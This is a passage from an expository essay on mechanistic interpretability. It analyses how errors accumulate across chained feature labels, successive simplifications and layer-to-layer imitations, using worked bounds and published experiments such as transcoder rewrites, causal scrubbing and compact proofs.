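Here $e_i$ is the largest error the described rule makes when it gets the network's true value as input. The gain $L_i$ is the most by which the rule can multiply a difference between two inputs. If the first input is exact, applying this inequality at every step gives

$$|x_n-y_n|\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{n}L_j$$

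The final product is 1 for the last step because no later step can amplify its error. With equal errors $e$ and equal gains $L\neq1$, the bound is $e\,(L^n-1)/(L-1)$. The table uses an illustrative error of 0.05 per step, for values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Gain per step | Bound after 5 steps | Part due to the first step | Bound after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
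| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 9.33 |

If the gains are above 1, the earliest labels need the most care, because every later step can amplify their errors. If the gains are below 1, early errors fade and the last labels matter most. The error bound also levels off as the chain gets longer, so a long chain can still be usable.

The actual error can be far below the bound because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. With a gain of 1 and independent errors that average zero and have a typical size of 0.05, the total error after five steps is typically about $0.05\sqrt5\approx0.11$ rather than 0.25. Using this smaller estimate requires knowing how the errors are related, which people often don't know for a network.

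Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they tried to prove that small transformers could find the largest of four numbers. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average. Checking every possible input proved this, but took an enormous amount of computation. Shorter proofs used an explanation of the mechanism and assumed that whatever it left out took the most damaging values possible. One short proof guaranteed an accuracy of 63%. A version that bounded the leftover errors less tightly guaranteed only about 0.0003%. A good explanation can still give such a low guarantee if it is too incomplete to rule out the worst case.

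A language model's last step is to choose the most probable word. When two candidates have almost equal scores, a tiny error in the predicted scores can change the choice, so there is no useful limit on how much this step can amplify an error.

### Adding up successive simplifications

Errors also build up as researchers construct an explanation. Researchers may replace the network with an imitation network, reduce that to an attribution graph, group the graph's features into supernodes, and write a one-sentence explanation. They might naturally compare each version with the one before, hoping that if the errors at each stage are small, the sentence will still describe the network fairly accurately.

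Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, work out when this hope is justified. Their measure of error takes an intervention in the simpler model, carries out the corresponding intervention in the more detailed one, and translates the result back. It then compares the two distributions of outcomes and keeps the largest difference over all interventions. For two successive simplifications $f$ and $g$, they prove that

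$$\text{error}(f\text{ then }g)\le\text{error}(f)+\text{error}(g)$$

This needs a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from the first model to the third never exceeds the sum of the distances through the second. Translating between models must also not increase distances, so its gain must be at most 1. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, has both properties.

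KL divergence, which interpretability researchers often use, does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Rischel and Weichwald give the example of a room with two air conditioners. One simplification of the causal model removes the second air conditioner's effect on the temperature, and the next removes the first one's effect too. With both air conditioners set to maximum, the KL divergences for the two stages are 0.22 and 0.39, which sum to 0.61, but the divergence between the first model and the last is 1.52. The first model gives a temperature above the lowest reading in 39% of cases, and the last in 0.01%. The Jensen–Shannon distances for the two stages are 0.2 and 0.22, and the total distance is 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42.

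Rischel and Weichwald construct two-stage cases in which the KL divergence is close to zero at each stage but arbitrarily large overall. A small KL divergence at every stage therefore doesn't show that the final diagram is close to the network.

When outputs either match or don't, as in the interchange intervention accuracy that Geiger and colleagues use, the mismatch rates at each step can be added to get an upper bound on the total mismatch rate. For example, if a detailed causal model matches the network on 95% of pairs, and a simpler model matches the detailed one on 90% of the same pairs, then the simpler model matches the network on at least 85%. The simpler model can differ from the network only on pairs where at least one of the two steps has a mismatch, and those are at most 5% + 10% = 15% of pairs.

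The sum of the stages' errors can be a valid upper bound on the total error but too loose to be useful. The Jensen–Shannon distance never exceeds 1, so ten stages with errors of 0.1 each give a bound that rules nothing out. The sum must also start with the difference between the network and its imitation, which is easy to forget when all the later work uses the imitation. The error of the final stage, from diagram to sentence, is undefined until someone turns the sentence into a causal model.

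### What a check is worth

Suppose that true labels pass a test 95% of the time and false ones 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a label that was right with probability 0.9 and passes the test is now right with probability

$$\frac{0.9\times0.95}{0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.30}\approx0.97$$

If all five labels pass, and both the errors and the test results are independent, the probability that all five are correct rises from 0.59 to 0.84. If they also pass a second, independent test of the same quality, it rises to 0.95. These figures are illustrative too, but they show that a fairly mediocre test can be well worth running on every label.

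The drawback is that only 54% of explanations would pass all five tests the first time. A failed label would still be right with probability 0.39, so it should be checked again rather than rejected automatically.

The benefit depends heavily on the test not being subject to the labeller's mistakes. In the example with the 8% misreading, five passes would raise joint correctness from 0.83 to 0.97, because five false labels would almost never all pass. But if the language model running the test misreads the prompt in the same way, and passes the misread labels as often as true ones, joint correctness would reach only 0.89. For the highway prompt, a useful test would be one where roads and rivers lead to different predictions, such as whether the features respond to text about a river with no road nearby.

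If there is time to test only one label, it should usually be the least certain one that the conclusion needs. Let $a$ be the probability that a true label passes and $b$ the probability that a false one does. A pass multiplies the probability of joint correctness by

$$\frac{a}{p_i\,a+(1-p_i)\,b}$$

When $a$ is greater than $b$, this factor is largest for the smallest $p_i$. Suppose that four labels are each right with probability 0.95 and "say Austin" is right with probability 0.6, so the probability that all five are right is 0.49. That probability rises to 0.67 if "say Austin" passes the test, but only to 0.51 if one of the others passes instead. "Say Austin" is also more likely to fail (31% against 8%), and a failure would save the effort of testing the rest of a faulty explanation.

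The same advice holds when label errors aren't independent, because the probability that all the labels are correct can't exceed the probability that the least certain one is. Even perfect tests of the other four labels could not guarantee a probability above 0.6 if "say Austin" remained untested. A researcher might still start with another label if testing it took much less work, was much more reliable, or could reveal a misreading that several labels share. Testing a label that the conclusion doesn't depend on makes it more likely that all the labels are correct, but adds no support for the conclusion.

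Testing the whole chain can't replace these checks, because it misses errors that cancel out. In the yes-or-no chain, finding that the conclusion is right raises the probability that every label is correct from 0.59 to 0.89. Repeating the test on that conclusion won't raise it further, since an explanation with two cancelling errors will pass every time. If the conclusion is wrong, the test doesn't show which label to correct.

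Testing every label does not replace testing the chain, because a connection can be wrong even when all the labels are right, and small failure rates add up. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues require both kinds of test. The step test gives each described step the network's real intermediate value and compares the output with the network's next value. The chain test runs the described steps from the beginning, each on the output of the one before, and compares the results with the network's. If each of five steps matches on 95% of inputs, the chain could still fail on as many as 25%, and with twenty such steps it could fail on all of them. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known 2023 analysis of a network that does modular addition tested the steps but not the chain. Both tests are easy to run, because a researcher only has to count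 the inputs on which the explanation and the network disagree.

The two kinds of test work well together because they miss different errors. In the yes-or-no chain, joint correctness is 0.84 when all five labels pass, and 0.89 when we know only that the conclusion is correct. With both results, it is 0.99, provided that the connections are as described and the label errors are independent.

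## Experiments on what happens when many descriptions are used together

The previous calculations used invented error rates, but a few experiments have measured what happens when researchers rely on many imperfect descriptions at once. In the most direct experiment, researchers tried to run part of a language model using its labels.

### Running a layer on its labels

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, trained an imitation of the MLP in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The imitation has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active on any one token, and an automatic pipeline wrote a one-sentence label for each feature. Llama 3 8B, the simulator, then predicted from each label how active the feature was on the last token of a passage. Paulo and Belrose replaced the real activations with these predictions and measured how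 well Pythia predicted the next word. Simulating the features on 10,000 passages took 327 million predictions.

Pythia's loss rose to that of an early version that had seen only 10–15% of the training text, which is about as much damage as setting the layer's output to zero did. If the labels had contained enough information, the model's performance would hardly have changed. The labels caused only part of the damage, because the imitation alone, with its true activations, set the model back to the level it had reached after 25% of its training.

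The main reason is that nearly all features are inactive at any moment, so even a low rate of false alarms produces far more wrong activations than right ones. In an invented case, 10 of 10,000 features are active. A simulator catches 90% of the active ones and wrongly activates 1% of the rest, which gives 9 true activations and about 100 false ones. In general, if $k$ of $N$ features are active, the simulator catches a share $t$ of them, and it wrongly activates a share $f$ of the others, then the share of its activations that are right is

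$$\frac{kt}{kt+(N-k)f}=\frac{9}{9+99.9}\approx 8\%$$

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the activations to be right. In the real experiment it was around 20%, or roughly 6,500 false activations per token, compared with at most 32 true ones.

This problem doesn't show up in the usual scores. Paulo and Belrose rated their labels by detection, using 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. A label with the invented error rates would get 94.5% of those passages right, which looks excellent. But the average feature in this experiment is active on only about one token in a thousand, so on ordinary text about 92% of the activations predicted from such a label would be wrong. Detection scores did help to identify better labels, since labels with higher scores had fewer false alarms and fewer misses.

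The researchers tried to correct for the false activations by ranking the simulator's predictions for each feature and replacing them with values of the same rank from the feature's true distribution. On 10,000 passages, this leaves only about ten predictions above zero for an average feature. The correction removes most of the false activations, but also any true ones that the simulator didn't rank near the top. Without it, replacing even 20% of the features spoiled the model's performance, and replacing all of them left the model little better than one that had barely been trained.

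The 10–15% result already includes this correction. When the researchers went further and took the true distribution from the test passages, the rewritten model did perform better than setting the layer's output to zero. Both corrections give the simulator information that isn't in the labels.

Predicting zero activation for every feature is also a difficult baseline to beat. It ignores the labels, yet it is right about 99.9% of the features on every token. It misses all the active features, which are the ones that matter, but it adds no noise.

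These results don't show that most of the labels were false. A label can be true but too vague to exclude similar contexts, and Llama 3 8B is a small simulator that may have misapplied good labels, so a stronger model might do better. However, the experiment tested only how well the labels predict when each feature is active. Each feature's effect on the rest of the model came from the imitation's exact weights, so a label's errors about what the feature promotes could not affect the results.

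### Two claims about a bracket checker

Redwood's study of a bracket-checking network, mentioned earlier for its drop from 88% and 84% to 72%, combined claims about successive steps, whereas the Pythia labels all applied to the same layer. The network has three layers with two attention heads each, and decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, reading from the right, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones.

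According to the explanation, a head in the first layer computes the share of opening brackets from each position to the end of the string. The MLPs turn these shares into yes-or-no results. Two later heads indicate whether the counts match and the string starts with an opening bracket, and another head indicates whether the second condition holds at every position.

Redwood Research began with the claim that these three later heads carry those results. The team then separately added accounts of how the two counting heads get their information and how the third head gets its own. Finally, they used causal scrubbing to test the claim and both accounts together. The scores use the baseline Redwood adopted, in which 0% is the loss with shuffled answers.

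| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| What the three heads report | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus the source for the counting heads | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same, plus the source for the third head | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Everything together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The team noted that the losses roughly add up, since 0.53 + 0.68 = 1.21. Multiplying the scores, which worked well for the induction heads, gives 74%. The measured 72% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is too large to show whether adding or multiplying fits better.

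But both of the longer hypotheses include the first claim, which has a loss of 0.30 by itself, so adding their losses counts that 0.30 twice. Counting it once gives an expected loss of 0.30 + 0.23 + 0.38 = 0.91 for the first claim and the two additions together. The measured loss of 1.22 is about three standard errors higher, assuming the runs were independent. The two additions therefore seem to raise the loss more together than their separate scores suggest. The effect on accuracy is much smaller (82% measured, compared with 84% if the separate effects simply added), perhaps because the loss penalises confident mistakes so heavily.

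When scrubbed according to the combined explanation, the network had a higher loss than a model that ignores its input would have. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57. The researchers later agreed that they should have reported this comparison. The scrubbed network was still right more often than a model that always answered "unbalanced", which would be right 74% of the time.

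The third head shows how small errors can accumulate inside a network. It looks for a failure at any position, so one false sign of failure is enough to make it report "unbalanced". In one version of the test, Redwood's team replaced the head's input at each position with the input from a different string that gave the same result there. Some replacements carried other signs that their own string was unbalanced. If each of 40 replacements did so with an invented probability of 2%, at least one would do so in

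$$1-0.98^{40}\approx 55\%$$

of strings. In the real test, the loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of less than 3%.

Adding detail to this version raised the score from 77% to 84%. The more detailed hypothesis let the team take different parts of each position's input from different strings, which weakened the false signs of failure. Redwood's researchers didn't consider the higher score a real improvement. The score can rise without the added claims being right, and when it falls, it doesn't show which claim is wrong.

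### Errors that grow from layer to layer

A graph can misrepresent the model before anyone has labelled it. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer test model with their largest imitation network, the most likely next word stayed the same on 50% of prompts. They had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very confident, so the remaining prompts were harder cases.

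Their attribution graphs use a corrected version of the imitation. For each prompt, this version adds back the imitation's error at each layer as a fixed amount and also keeps attention fixed. Its outputs therefore match the model's exactly on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is no evidence that the two networks work in the same way. To test whether they do, the researchers made the same change in both networks and compared the effects in later layers.

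Besides the cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, they found a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Suppose that the error is relative to the size of the real effect $u$, that the predicted effect $v$ is $c$ times as large, and that the angle between them is $\theta$. Then

$$\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{\|u\|^2}=1+c^2-2c\cos\theta$$

With a cosine of 0.8 and equal sizes ($c=1$), this is 0.4. The reported figures are therefore what we would expect if the imitation got the size of the effect about right and only its direction wrong.

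Ameisen and colleagues report that over more layers, the predicted direction gets worse gradually, but errors in size can become catastrophic. If the predicted effect were three times too large, with the cosine still at 0.8, the squared error would be 5.2, much worse than predicting no effect at all (an error of 1). They suspect the size errors occur because the graph leaves out a rescaling step that the real model performs in every layer. A larger imitation network was slightly worse on direction and more clearly worse on size.

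An explanation may therefore be usable for predicting which way a distant node will move, even when it can't be used to predict how far. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This is good evidence that the graphs tend to rank influences correctly, but weak evidence that they get the size of each one right.

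Testing how the "Dallas" feature affects the "say Austin" feature is more informative than testing each link between them by itself, because the effect has to pass through the intermediate steps. According to Ameisen and colleagues, interventions are almost bound to confirm a direct connection between two features if attention is held fixed, because the graph and the intervention then measure nearly the same thing.

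Using fewer nodes makes an explanation easier to get right but leaves more out. For one acronym prompt, the researchers pruned the graph to different sizes and measured how much of the input to its important nodes came from features still in the graph. The share was 87% with 236 nodes, 70% with 55 and 58% with 27. If each label independently had a 90% chance of being right, all 27 would be right about 6% of the time, and all 55 about 0.3% of the time. At that accuracy, pruning alone can't solve the problem, because even the smallest of these graphs would probably contain a wrong label.

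### When the graph skips a step

Errors should grow less over a shorter chain. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, imitation networks whose features can write directly to every later layer. Paths from the prompt to the answer averaged 2.3 steps in the resulting graphs, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own imitation. But a path can also be short because the imitation has left out a step the model performs.

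*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a tiny hand-built network. It has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. The first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$. The second layer has a single neuron, which is active only if the inputs differ in both pairs.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on this network. It reproduced every activation perfectly, but when pushed hard enough to use few features, it used none in the second layer. Four of its first-layer features responded to the four input combinations for which the answer is "true", and added that answer directly to the second layer's output. Its graph therefore shows a look-up table, although the network compares the pairs first and then combines the results. Imitating each layer separately revealed both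 steps.

Even if every label on the cross-layer graph were perfect (for example, "$a$ and $c$ are 1, $b$ and $d$ are −1"), the explanation would still be false, as with the memorising model B in the Dallas example. Removing the second layer's neuron would reveal this, because the network can't give the answer without it, while the graph has nothing in that layer to remove.

The training penalty encourages this shortcut. It is lower when few features are active and when they write weakly, but it combines a feature's writing strengths in different layers by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A feature that writes with strength 1 to two layers adds $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.4$ to the penalty, while two features that each write with strength 1 to one layer add 2. One early feature that does both jobs therefore gets a lower penalty than two features that represent the real steps.

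It is less clear how often this happens in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate imitations had similar numbers across layers. In cross-layer graphs of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all direct contributions to the answer came from the first two layers. Both findings fit the theory, but neither proves that the graphs are wrong.

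The researchers also compared graphs of Gemma 2 2B completing a well-known software licence, where the next word after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" is "sell". The graph built from the separate imitations had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed the answer to "selling". The same features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Someone explaining this graph would describe general grammar working alongside memory. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had simply memorised the text, so an explanation of it would mention only memory.

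Nobody knows which account is right, because Gemma's mechanism, unlike the tiny network's, is unknown. A look-up table is also unusually easy to build for a network with only 16 possible inputs. Still, the bias is towards omitting steps. The "Texas" step in the Dallas graph came from a cross-layer transcoder, and the California swap confirmed that the model can use it. A graph without such a step would be much weaker evidence that the model had memorised its answer.

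### Why small remainders ruin a proof

In 2024, Gross and colleagues faced a stricter version of the same problem when they tried to prove how accurate their number-comparing transformers were. In these models, one attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. The shorter proofs rely on this explanation and assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out.

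| How the proof treats the model | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treats the model's three paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplifies within the paths, with a correction for shared inputs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ only in how much the proof accounts for relationships between errors. Suppose one part of a model contributes $y$ and another contributes $-y$, where $y$ is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately allows $y$ to be 0 in the first part and 10 in the second, so its lower bound on the sum is −10. The correction prevents much of this kind of mistake, and it doubled the guarantee without making either part more accurate.

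For other remainders, the researchers found no such relationship to use. The head's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices together. The product is almost a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is roughly 600 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so reducing the product to this pattern does little harm. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would save more work, but the researchers must then assume that the remainders reinforce one another as badly as possible. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

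An invented example shows how large the gap can be. Four matrices each multiply one direction by 10 and a second direction by 1, and the explanation ignores the second direction. In the true product, the two directions have strengths of 10,000 and 1, so the explanation has left out almost nothing. But a proof that knows only the size of each leftover must allow each one to feed into the main direction of the next matrix. Its bound on the total error is

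$$(10+1)^4-10^4=4641$$

or 46% of the main effect. With a leftover of 10% per matrix, the relative bound for $m$ matrices is $1.1^m-1$, which passes 100% at the eighth.

An ablation would give a much more favourable impression. When Gross and colleagues set to zero the part of the attention scores that depends on the order of the numbers, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. That part evidently does nothing useful, but a proof has to rule out every way it might do harm. They speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such noise stays harmless from layer to layer. If so, better labels alone would not produce a guarantee.

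They suggest using a typical-case estimate instead, which would assume that unexplained remainders have no special relationship unless someone finds one. This would be more useful in practice but would no longer be a guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, and recommends compact proofs as a general way to evaluate explanations of mechanisms. The method it describes still aims for a worst-case bound, so anyone using it would still have to assume the worst about unexplained remainders.

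### Has anyone varied only the number of steps?

These experiments can't be put on one scale, because they combine different kinds of error and compare the result with different baselines.

| Experiment | What was inexact | What the researchers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Labels, and the simulator's use of them | Up to 32,768 labels in one layer |
| Redwood's bracket checker | Claims about what each part carries | Two accounts of where heads get their information |
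| Ameisen and colleagues | The imitation of the model | The effects of one change over successive layers |
| Gross and colleagues | Whatever the explanation leaves out | Worst cases for several parts of one small model |

Only the first of these four experiments tests labels written in words. None varies the number of labelled steps in a chain while keeping label quality the same. In the bracket checker, each added claim had its own accuracy, so the drop from 93% to 72% mixes the effect of having more claims with the effect of having worse ones.

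Paulo and Belrose came closest. They also replaced only part of the layer, choosing the features either by score or at random. When the best-scoring labels are chosen first, average quality falls as more are added. Random choice keeps average quality about the same, so mainly the number of labels changes. The loss rose as they replaced more features, and replacing randomly chosen features raised it more than setting the features to zero. But all these features are in one layer, so no label depended on the output of another. Paulo and Belrose didn't try several layers at once because they expected rewriting every MLP to make the model unusable.

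Planted models would allow a cleaner experiment. Researchers could build circuits that apply the same kind of operation two, four or eight times in a row, label them correctly, then replace 10% of the labels with wrong ones. A simulator would use each set of labels to predict the effects of interventions. In one version the errors would be independent, and in another they would all fall in the same explanations. Repeating the test with eight operations side by side would separate the effect of a longer chain from the effect of having more labels.
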